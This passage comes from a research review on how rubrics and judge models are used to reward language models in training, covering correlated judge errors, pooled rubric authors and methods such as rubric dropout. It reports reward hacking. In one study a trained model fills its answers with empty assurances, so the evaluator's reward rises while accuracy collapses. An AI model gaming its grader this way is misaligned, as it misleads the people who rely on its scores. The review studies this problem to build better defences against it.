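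The real decline is slower, because judges find some criteria easier to apply than others. Among 843 criteria with complete verdicts, the share that survived fell from 49.9% with 4 systems to 24.8% with 12. Each added system still made it harder for a criterion to survive.

The researchers replaced unanimity with a softer rule, which estimates how often the judges agree on a criterion and keeps it if the estimate is high enough:

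$$\frac{1 + \text{answers on which all judges agree}}{2 + \text{all answers}} \ge 0.80$$

On a legal benchmark, this raised the chance-corrected agreement between the judges' majority verdicts and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. The rule selects criteria that judges can apply consistently, so "States 100 °C" would pass easily. The researchers also point out that their method cannot recover a quality that no criterion in the pool covers.

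### Several models and one merger

Li and colleagues built RubricHub by having several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, draft rubrics for each prompt. Each model reads the question, a reference answer and a set of principles before writing its draft. A model then merges the drafts into one list. Finally, a model compares two of the best answers and adds stricter criteria that distinguish an excellent answer from an exceptional one.

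Li and colleagues say they use several models to counter "perspective bias", in which one model's blind spots and preferences produce a narrow standard that rejects valid answers for looking different. To see what each step contributes, they trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on rubrics from successive versions of the process and tested it on two medical benchmarks, HealthBench and LLMEval-Med.

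| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model (GPT-5.1), simple instructions | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Adding principles and a reference answer | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Adding drafts from several models, merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Adding stricter criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Moving from one author to several added 1.2 points on one benchmark and 1.5 on the other. Better instructions for a single author had added about twice as much. Li and colleagues report only one score per version, so a difference of a point or so could come from variation between training runs. Merging several drafts will also usually produce a longer rubric, so the gain may not come from the number of authors alone.

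Under the merging instructions, the model receives two rubrics and may combine two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing. It must keep criteria with different thresholds separate, such as ">50%" and ">60%". By that rule, "States 100 °C" and "about 90 °C" would both stay in the rubric and cancel each other, as in the pooled row of the boiling example. The instructions' section on conflicts deals with wording and weights. The model might still remove the wrong temperature when it checks each criterion for relevance to the prompt, but a criterion about the sea-level boiling point is relevant enough to pass.

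When two merged criteria have different weights, the model keeps the higher one. If one author gives the cooking time 2 points and another gives it 5, the merged rubric gives it 5. So when one author overrates a criterion, the other's lower weight doesn't reduce it, whereas averaging would have given 3.5 here.

### One model in five roles

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the rubric's author by using one model in several roles instead of several models. In this method, called Multi-Role Rubric Generation, the model writes a rubric five times, as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role, it sees the question and a sample answer, and writes a handful of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A program then joins the five lists and deletes a criterion only if its text exactly matches an earlier one.

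In one example, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The generic rubric gives 3 points for listing all the companies, while the five-role rubric gives 3 points for admitting that this is impractical and narrowing the scope. The generic author made the same mistake as the model in RubricBench that demanded code to handle "all the cases", but at least one of the five roles avoided it.

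Five rubrics contain more criteria than one, so any five might work equally well. Fu and colleagues tested this by generating the generic rubric five times and joining the drafts in the same way. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that acted as both author and judge. On RewardBench-2, the judge must score the right answer above all of the wrong ones, usually three, so a tie counts as a failure and a guess succeeds about a quarter of the time.

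| Rubrics | RewardBench-2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One generic draft | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| Five generic drafts | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Best single role (educator) | 37.8% | 44.8% |
| Five roles | 51.2% | 55.1% |
| Five roles, then merged by a model | 46.2% | 47.1% |

Repeating the generic author added 3.6 points on RewardBench-2. Replacing the repeats with roles added another 7.3, even though each role alone did worse on that benchmark than the generic draft. The formula predicts this when changing the instructions lowers the correlation between drafts enough to make up for their larger individual errors. Removing any one role usually changed the result only moderately.

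Assigning roles to a model can't give it knowledge that it lacks. If the model has learned that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, the rubrics it writes as a domain expert and as an educator will both contain that error. Roles are more likely to help by reducing omissions, since each one directs attention to qualities that a generic author might skip.

The gains after training were smaller. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 chat prompts, with GPT-4o as the rubric author and a larger model as the judge. On BiGGen Bench, a general test of open-ended tasks, Qwen scored 57.8 before training, 62.0 with the best single-author rubrics and 63.7 with the five-role rubrics. On a set of difficult HealthBench questions, it scored 25.6, 28.7 and 32.1, respectively.

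The parts of the HealthBench score show where the last 3.4 points came from.

| Part of the score | Untrained | Generic draft | Five roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21.5 | 25.8 | 24.3 |
| Completeness | 14.9 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Context awareness | 16.9 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| Communication quality | 40.6 | 43.0 | 55.1 |
| Instruction following | 34.0 | 35.5 | 42.0 |

Most of the extra gain came from communication and instruction following, while accuracy and completeness were slightly lower than with the generic rubric. Having an educator and a linguist among the rubric writers could well have caused this. Fu and colleagues didn't train a model on five generic drafts, so the training results can't separate the effect of the roles from that of having more criteria.

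### Why a merging model becomes the author again

Fu and colleagues also had a model merge overlapping criteria from the five lists and remove conflicting ones. Accuracy fell for every model they tested. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the merge removed 5.0 of the 7.3 points that the roles had gained over repeated drafts on RewardBench-2, and 8.0 of the 10.0 on JudgeBench. The larger GPT-OSS models lost more than 12 points on both benchmarks, so a more capable merging model didn't solve the problem.

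A merging model decides which criteria say the same thing and which side of a conflict to keep. Those decisions shape the whole rubric, and only one model makes them. If the merge adds an independent error with variance Var(*m*), the total is

$$\text{Var}(b)\left(r + \frac{1-r}{A}\right) + \text{Var}(m)$$

and *A* does not divide the last term. With four authors, a correlation of 0.5 and the standard deviation of 0.10 used above, a merging error of 0.061 is enough to bring the total back to 0.10, where a single author started. If one model merges the rubrics for every prompt in a dataset, its habits recur across the dataset as a single author's would.

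When three roles write the same criterion in different words, the repetition gives it more weight, and Fu and colleagues suggest that such agreement can signal importance. Merging the three into one also removes that signal, as deleting the duplicate temperature criterion did in the boiling example.

The gain that Li and colleagues found after merging doesn't contradict this, because they compared a merged rubric with a single author's, while Fu and colleagues compared a merged rubric with the unmerged lists. In the five-role experiment, the merged rubric also beat the generic drafts. Li and colleagues didn't test an unmerged pool, which might have done better still but would have required more judging.

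Pooling several authors' drafts can add a lot of grading work. Rubrics from one of the methods compared in *Rubricon* (2026) average about 20 criteria, so pooling five drafts of that length could require about 100 verdicts per response.

The quality of each author can matter more than the number of sources. *PaperGym* (2026) trained a small model to write research plans, with rubrics from two sources. Dropping one source lowered the model's two test scores by 0.97 and 0.21, and dropping the other lowered them by 1.87 and 1.11. Replacing the model that generated the rubrics lowered the scores by 2.00 and 1.18.

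None of these experiments changes only the number of authors. RubricHub adds a merging step along with the extra models, the five roles all use the same model, and the two sources in *PaperGym* are different kinds of source.

### Averaging under training pressure

Researchers have tested averaging for longer with reward models. The theory is encouraging when errors are independent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if an imperfect reward is close enough to the true one, the gains from training on it carry over to the true reward, and derives how quickly an average of several reward models becomes that close. But if all the models share an error, their average approaches the true reward plus that error.

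Afrin and Shihab examine what happens when a system generates *K* responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. If *v* bounds the variance of the averaged error and the errors have no heavy tails, the expected loss of quality compared with the best response available is at most

$$2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

The bound on the loss is proportional to the standard deviation of the error, so using several authors reduces both by the same proportion. With 16 responses, the bound is 0.47 for one author, 0.37 for four authors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 0.24 for four authors whose errors are independent. Going from 16 responses to 80 raises each figure by about a quarter. These are worst cases, and the actual loss in the simulations never exceeded 12% of the bound.

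They also prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Adding any pattern in the responses to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score the same. If all the rubric authors ask for 100 °C, their scores look just as they would if 100 °C were right. Disagreement between the judges measures only the part of the error that averaging would shrink.

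On real data the benefit was small. Afrin and Shihab had five judge models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging all five judges' scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answer. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement or weighting the judges by their errors did not choose detectably better answers than the plain average. The small model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, which left little room for any method to outperform the others.

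Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested for longer whether averaging still helps during training. They rewarded a small model for mathematics answers according to how confidently an evaluator model answered "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With further training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be right.

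Averaging the verdicts of four different evaluators, one of them the model in training, made the reward smoother. The late collapse still happened, because the policy found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted. Showing the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the prompts did far more to prevent it.

All four evaluators answered the same question, so the experiment varied the judges but not the author. The result is still relevant to pooled rubrics, because training will exploit any errors the members of a group share. For example, the merged RubricHub criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on still leaned heavily toward rewarding what a response contains.

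## Do different models make different mistakes?

How much extra rubric authors help depends mainly on *r*, the correlation between their errors. Most of the evidence about *r* comes from two related tasks, answering exam questions and grading text, because researchers can check those against known answers. In both, models from different companies make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance.

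### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option among the questions both got wrong. Including questions both got right would have inflated the figure, since accurate models agree on those anyway.

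Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models guessing among them would pick the same one a third of the time. When both models were wrong, the average pair picked the same option 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for guessing.

Guessing is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers usually make one wrong option more tempting than the others, and two people who had never met might both choose it. A third test avoids that problem by having twenty models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions and comparing their ratings with the researchers' own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. But both models are compared with the same human ratings, so any oddity in those ratings raises the correlation.

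Accurate models had more errors in common than weak ones. On Helm, the researchers' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points. Wrong answer keys may explain part of the overlap among accurate models, because good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Stronger models tend to write better rubrics, but if the pattern also holds for rubrics, using several strong models may give a developer less variety than their number suggests.

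Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for the others, the judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, the model it grades is right on 60%, and both are wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, the judge scores the model at 60%, its true accuracy. If they do so in 60% of those cases, the score is 64%.

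Something similar can happen when rubric authors work from a reference answer that a model wrote. Li and colleagues instructed the models that wrote RubricHub's rubrics to treat the reference answer as "authoritative context". If several authors share a reference answer that wrongly says water boils at 100 °C at 3,000 metres, they will probably all ask for 100 °C, however different the models are.

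### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as a panel of nine models from seven developers. In two of the tasks, the judges decided whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, they chose the better of two explanations for a short story. For each of these tasks, Kohli used 1,000 items from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item, and counted the majority label as correct. The fourth task used RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers.

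Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the average correlation between the judges' errors. Afrin and Shihab's formula for effective group size turns that correlation into a number of effective votes. Kohli also simulated nine judges that had the same error rates but voted independently, allowing for the difficulty of each item.

| Task | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote correct | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
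|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better answer (RewardBench) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority vote was barely better than the best single judge on one task and worse on the other three, although a developer would need the correct labels to know which judge was best. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they agreed on.

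Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. On MNLI, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.389 across developers and about 0.44 within one. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Rewording the instructions made no real difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

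Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label. Ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. This comparison somewhat favours people because the correct label was whichever one most people chose. If people share a convention that models don't, the models' departures from it count as shared errors.

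If rubric authors' errors were as correlated as these judges' errors, four authors would count as 1.7 to 2.0 independent ones. Using four authors would reduce a rubric error of 0.10 to between 0.070 and 0.076, and adding more would never reduce it below about 0.06. These figures are only a rough guide, because picking one of three labels is a very different task from writing a list of criteria.

The experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch is closer to rubric grading, and its judges are newer. They collected 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a response and a criterion and divided them into nine panels. On the seven panels with graded levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For essays by English learners, agreement was 0.38 among judges and 0.18 between judges and labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. For chatbot replies, it was 0.66 and 0.31.

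A shared offset could produce much of this gap, and the classifier Jev and the language models gave lower marks than people on six of the seven panels. Marks that are too low by the same amount for every response do not change the ranking. Other shared errors were harder to dismiss. Rao and Callison-Burch found that sending a cheap judge's uncertain cases to a second model gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, because the second model was mostly wrong on the same cases. Each company's more expensive model also repeated the errors.

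Decider, a classifier built by further training a Qwen model, was an exception on the essays, where it matched 47.1% of the human labels. Jev matched 13.4% and the three language models between 14.1% and 29.8%, although all of them read the same criteria. The human raters matched one another about 51% of the time. Different training can therefore change which mistakes a model makes, though switching to another company's model often doesn't.

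### Combining judges whose errors are related

Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time, and two of them always vote the same way. Those two pass a response and the third fails it. If good and bad responses are equally common, a rule that treats the judges as independent gives the response a 70% chance of being good. But the second matching vote adds no information, so the correct figure is 50%.

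Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, correct for this with a model from physics, where it describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. Let *J_j* be 1 if judge *j* passes a response and 0 if not, and let *y* be the true label. The probability of a set of votes is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\Big)$$

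The number *h_j* measures how readily judge *j* passes a response with a given label (good or bad), and *W_jk* measures how strongly judges *j* and *k* tend to pass it together. If the *W_jk* values are the same for good and bad responses, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for this tendency. If they differ, the best rule also depends on which judges agree.

The researchers prove that a rule assuming independence can keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges vote, even if each judge is better than chance. In their example, most of the judges sometimes choose the wrong label together, and the rule treats this as overwhelming evidence. A rule that knows the pattern of dependence makes almost no errors with enough judges, because strong agreement on either label occurs only when one particular label is correct. Real judges may not follow such a convenient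 pattern. With ten real judges rating relevance, toxicity and summaries, the researchers' method did better than the usual voting rules.

*CARE* (2026) addresses judges who share a preference for an irrelevant feature, such as length or a formal style. It treats each score as a mixture of true quality and shared preferences, and estimates both without human labels. Suppose two answers both deserve a 6, but one is long. Judge A adds 0.5 for length and judge B adds 0.1, so the long answer gets 6.5 and 6.1 while the short one gets 6.0 from both. The long answer's average is therefore 0.3 too high. The 0.4 difference between its two scores helps estimate how much length affected them. If judge A's preference is known to be five times as strong as judge B's, subtracting a quarter of that difference from judge B's score gives 6.0. On 12 benchmarks, *CARE* reduced the error of the combined scores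 by up to 26.8%.

Both methods need a lot of data and some variety among the judges. For ten judges, the full Ising model has 110 numbers to estimate besides the share of good responses. The length example works because the judges favour length to different degrees. If both judges added 0.5, the bonus could not be detected from the scores, as Afrin and Shihab proved for any error that all the judges share. Kohli makes a similar objection to such methods, and found in tests that two established ways of weighting judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one.

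A developer could treat each author's rubric as a judge and look for preferences that only some authors have. That might expose habits, such as always asking for a practical consequence, because they recur across prompts. A one-time error, such as a wrong temperature in one rubric, would be much harder to find this way.

### Do differently worded rubrics contain different mistakes?

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write rubrics and use them to grade text from four datasets of chatbot replies, casual dialogue, news summaries and biomedical summaries. They conclude that standards are consistent within a model but fragmented across models. Chen and colleagues repeat this conclusion in their survey. It would be good news for a developer who pools rubrics from different models, if it meant that the models' errors were independent.

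To test whether a rubric transfers, Siro and colleagues had the other models apply the rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama. They then calculated the intraclass correlation between those models' scores for each criterion.

| Rubric author | Casual dialogue | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.40 to 0.78 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Llama | 0.73 to 0.81 | −0.02 to 0.19 |

This comparison keeps the rubric author fixed and varies the judge, so it shows whether judges apply one rubric the same way, not whether two authors make the same mistakes. The poor results on biomedical summaries aren't specific to model-written rubrics, since the same models' scores on those summaries correlated with the human scores at only −0.09 to 0.30 when they used the human rubric.

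The lists of criteria are more informative. For casual dialogue, GPT-4o and Llama both chose coherence, engagement and relevance. GPT-4o added creativity, depth, humour and politeness, while Llama added fluency and understanding of the context. For biomedical summaries, the human experts had rated readability, coherence, redundancy and informativeness. GPT-4o's list covered redundancy through conciseness but left out coherence, while Llama's included coherence but nothing about redundancy. Pooling the two lists would have covered all four criteria.

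Wording is a poor guide to whether two rubric authors share an error. Suppose the correct answer to a question about water's boiling point is about 90 °C. One author might write "States 100 °C" and another "Gives the standard boiling point of water". These criteria share little text but reward the same wrong answer. "Gives the boiling point as about 90 °C" and "Gives the boiling point as about 100 °C" differ by a single number but reward different answers. A developer who measures diversity by comparing text would wrongly count the first pair as diverse and the second as nearly identical.

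Models may also share a general weakness as rubric authors. *RubricRAG*, a 2026 study of rubric writing, found that models working without examples tend to write generic criteria that leave out necessary detail. Pooling several such rubrics would mostly add length without supplying that detail. *RubricRAG* reduced both missing and unfounded criteria by showing the model human-approved rubrics for similar questions, though the new rubrics were more repetitive.

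### An omission that pooling did not remove

RubricHub is the best available case of several strong models writing rubrics for the same prompts. In the merged criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, about nine tenths of the weight still went to criteria that reward a response for containing something. It is more likely that the models all left out the same kind of criterion than that one model's oversight caused the imbalance, since the other models should have corrected much of it.

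However, the models' omission of faults comes at least partly from the instructions Li and colleagues gave them. These allow weights only from 0 to 10, so a rubric author can't deduct points for a fault. They also ask for criteria that encourage detailed steps and examples and, on risky topics, explicit cautions and referrals to professionals. A separate set of instructions asked for 3 to 25 failures to penalise, each worth between −1 and −10 points, so the models can list faults when asked. Li and colleagues chose to use only positive weights after penalties lowered their scores. *GenRubric* (2026) later extended the RubricHub method to add cautious negative criteria for clear, observable errors.

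Rubrics with positive weights can still check for faults, though. A response can earn points for meeting a criterion like "Makes no false claims", and the example rubric in the instructions has one criterion against contradictions and another against redundant or off-topic text. The rubric authors could have written more criteria like these but mostly didn't.

HealthBench's human-written rubrics lean the same way, but less strongly, with 22.5% of the weight on checking for errors or unwanted content, more than two and a half times the share in RubricHub. The physicians who wrote them could include penalties but still focused mostly on what an answer should include, which suggests that the task itself causes part of this lean. The two sets cover different prompts, and a language model sorted the criteria in both, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

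Rubric authors can omit the same criterion without influencing one another. Suppose each author independently has a 10% chance of including a check for false claims. The chance that nobody includes it is 73% with three authors and 35% with ten. Pooling rubrics works well for criteria that most authors think of and some forget, but it often misses criteria that hardly any author thinks of, even if the authors' choices are completely independent.

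Rubric authors that omit the check all make the same error on the same response. In the boiling example, an answer that adds the false claim about salt gets full marks under each of their rubrics, so its average score is also full marks. Their errors on that point have a correlation of 1, even if the rest of their rubrics are worded differently.

### When the policy supplies its own reward

A developer with no separate author can have the policy produce its own reward, but then the policy and the grader make the same mistakes. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, using questions that have a single correct answer. In one common method, the policy answers a question several times, and its most frequent answer becomes the answer key.

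Suppose the policy answers the boiling question eight times. Five rollouts give 100 °C, two give the correct answer of 90 °C, and one gives 95 °C. The majority rule assigns the five wrong rollouts a reward of 1 and the others 0. Under GRPO, those five each get an advantage of +0.77, and the other three, including the two correct ones, each get −1.29. After the update, the policy answers 100 °C more often, which makes the next majority larger.

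Tan and colleagues measure the damage with the average gap between the reward *r_i* and the correct reward *r_i*\*:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^*|$$

Here *G* is the number of rollouts. In the example, the five wrong rollouts and the two right ones all get the wrong reward, so the figure is 7/8. If the majority had been right, it would have been zero. A softer rule gives each rollout a reward equal to the share of rollouts with the same answer. This lowers the figure to 0.59, but the wrong answer still gets the highest reward.

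To separate the causes, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic and corrupted its rewards in controlled ways. With total error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, because it pushes the policy toward wrong answers instead of just weakening the push toward right ones. Linking the reward more closely to the policy's own answers reinforced learning when the majority was right and reinforced errors when it was wrong. Having the policy judge its answers instead of counting them weakened this link overall, but the link stayed strong for wrong answers.

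The experiments did not involve rubrics, but a policy that writes its own criteria could fall into the same loop. A policy that treats 100 °C as the boiling point of water everywhere will tend to write the criterion "States 100 °C" and also to give that answer. Because it already gives the answer often, the first update can reinforce it. If a separate author wrote the rubric, the policy might give the wrongly rewarded answer only rarely, and training would take a while to reinforce it.

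Tan and colleagues' remedy replaces the single policy with several that share one reward. Suppose 100 °C makes up 62.5% of the first policy's answers, 25% of the second's and 12.5% of the third's, while 90 °C makes up 25%, 62.5% and 75%. The average share is 54% for 90 °C and 33% for 100 °C, so the first policy's mistake no longer determines the reward. The method also uses disagreement between the policies to help select rollouts, in order to catch confident mistakes. It scored 6.2% higher than the best self-rewarding method and came within 3.6% of training with verified answers. If most of the policies had started with the same wrong belief, averaging their answers would have reinforced it.

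## What can be done during training if there is only one author?

Adding authors requires more grading, and the new authors may share the first author's mistakes. A developer who keeps a single author's rubric can still vary which criteria count, tighten the conditions for credit, revise the criteria or stop training early. Researchers designed most of these remedies for judges that give credit too easily, so not all of them address the author's own errors.

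### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

A criterion that counts at every step is a steady target. If a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well organized" on thousands of prompts, training reinforces the summary on all of them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make the target less steady. At each training step, their algorithm drops a random fraction *f* of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and scores the rollouts on the rest:

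$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here *m_k* is 1 if criterion *k* stays and 0 if it drops out. All rollouts for a prompt share the same selection, which keeps their scores comparable. The judge marks the whole rubric in one call anyway, so the method requires no extra judging.

The paper's own analysis shows what this can and can't do. Let *δ_ki* be the verdict on criterion *k* for rollout *i*, minus the group's average verdict on that criterion. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the rollout's advantage under the full rubric is proportional to *u_i* = Σ *w_k* *δ_ki*. If each criterion drops out independently with probability *f*, then

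$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(m)] = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \text{Var}[u_i(m)] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{ki}^2$$

On average, dropout shrinks every rollout's advantage by the same factor, so it favours the same rollouts as the full rubric, but it adds more noise to a lead that comes from fewer criteria. Suppose two rollouts each lead their group by about 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other spread evenly over four. With *f* = 0.5, the standard deviation of the lead is about 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Noisier signals slow learning, so a trick that depends on one criterion should spread more slowly than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

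In the earlier example of eight rollouts for the boiling question, one says 100 °C and the rubric wrongly rewards it. The rubric has four criteria, so the algorithm can drop only one at a time, and the temperature counts in three updates out of four. The wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65 in those updates and zero in the fourth, when all eight scores are equal. Its average advantage is +1.98, so training still moves toward 100 °C, but more slowly. With a sound rubric, dropout would slow learning of the right temperature in the same way. Dropout also leaves the relative weights unchanged on average, and it can't select a criterion that the author never wrote.

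In one of the paper's examples, a user asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. One of the 16 criteria in the RubricHub rubric requires each of two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice. Dropout would reduce how often training rewards that repetition, but would not eliminate the reward.

The experiments trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the models on different prompts and rubrics from HealthBench-Hard and the science benchmark ResearchQA. Sonnet gave the 8-billion-parameter model these scores.

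| Prompts | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best score but reduced the decline that followed. Between its peak and step 600, the science model lost 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a lower average score late in training than dropping none.

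The medical gains may be due to chance. Two runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the same 50% setting averaged 26.2 and 23.1, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2. The science gains are larger, but each comes from a single run.

Rubrics often state one requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The largest gain was on the 4-billion-parameter medical model, although ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs.

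### Requiring evidence before credit

Judges sometimes give credit for content that isn't in the answer. In one example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. A criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. An answer that only says guidelines differ between regions still gets credit.

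To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon asked GPT-5.5 to take 1,000 rollouts that had earned credit on a criterion and delete everything needed to meet it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. GPT-5.5 may have left some of the required content in place, so the true rates could be lower.

Their method has the judge give each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion's final score is the lowest of the three. For example, a remark that cooking is "different" at altitude might score well on satisfaction, but it gets 0 for content, and therefore 0 for the criterion, because it doesn't mention a longer cooking time.

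Two further terms apply to the whole response:

$$R = \min(\text{rubric score},\ U)\cdot\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

*U* rates how well evidence supports all the response's claims, and *Q* is the lowest of the response's ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. These terms in effect add a general check for unsupported claims and padding to every rubric, which covers some of the author's omissions. The response with the false claim about salt gets full marks from the boiling rubric, but if the judge rates its overall support at 0.7, the reward can't exceed 0.7. The terms don't add specific criteria that the author forgot, such as mentioning a drug interaction.

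The support score can also keep a wrong criterion from rewarding a wrong answer if the judge has the correct fact. A response that says 100 °C satisfies "States 100 °C", but it gets 0 for support and earns no credit for that criterion. A response that says 90 °C fails the criterion, so the two tie at 0.6 if they are otherwise complete. If the judge rates the wrong response's overall support below 0.6, the correct response scores higher. A judge that shares the author's mistake would still reward 100 °C.

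MetaRubric also changes the rubric between stages of training. It groups criteria by importance and raises the weights of groups that the policy fails more often than average. This can't correct an author who ranks a filename above the right recommendation, because the groups must keep their order of importance and no weight can rise by more than 20%. It can also give wrong criteria more weight. A policy that correctly says 90 °C always fails "States 100 °C", so many such errors in one group can raise that group's weight.

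The third change rewords vague criteria. A model reads the policy's responses and revises a criterion, for example turning "considers the patient's location" into "asks for the patient's location". The new wording must bring the judge closer to a reference panel on held-out cases and keep the original requirement. Rewording helps with unclear thresholds, but it can't replace a false requirement or add a missing one. GPT-5.4-mini also serves as judge, proposer, reviewer and panel, so agreement with the panel measures one model's consistency with itself.

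The results for Qwen3-4B on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard show how hard it is to credit the rubric changes.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.83 |
| GRPO, original rubric | 10.56 |
| Dr. GRPO | 13.28 |
| MetaRubric | 13.02 |
| Fresh training on MetaRubric's final rubric | 9.04 |

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO, but so did Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each figure comes from one run. The final rubric trained a worse model than the original did, which suggests that the revisions didn't make the criteria more correct. Fan and Yoon conclude that the benefit comes from matching the rubric to the policy's errors at each stage. Physicians wrote the original HealthBench criteria, so the result is also weak evidence about repairing a model author's mistakes.

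### Adding criteria as the policy changes

A method can correct a rubric's omissions only by writing new criteria. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses per prompt, each with one response from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and turns the differences into about eight extra criteria. In one example, the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide rewards saying that limewater turns milky. Under that rubric, an answer that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide scores the same as one that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. Comparing the two answers brings out the difference, which can then become a new criterion.

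Qwen2.5-7B won 46.4% of comparisons on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval after training on fixed human-written rubrics, and 55.0% after training with the extra criteria. Its win rates on Arena-Hard were 52.4% and 56.5%. The AlpacaEval gain shrank to 2.4 points (28.0% to 30.4%) when the scoring corrected for length.

The paper also proves that the error in the training gradient is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that every criterion already in the rubric is correct, so it doesn't cover the incorrect criterion "States 100 °C". The instructions ask o3-mini for differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and this rubric already has a temperature criterion.

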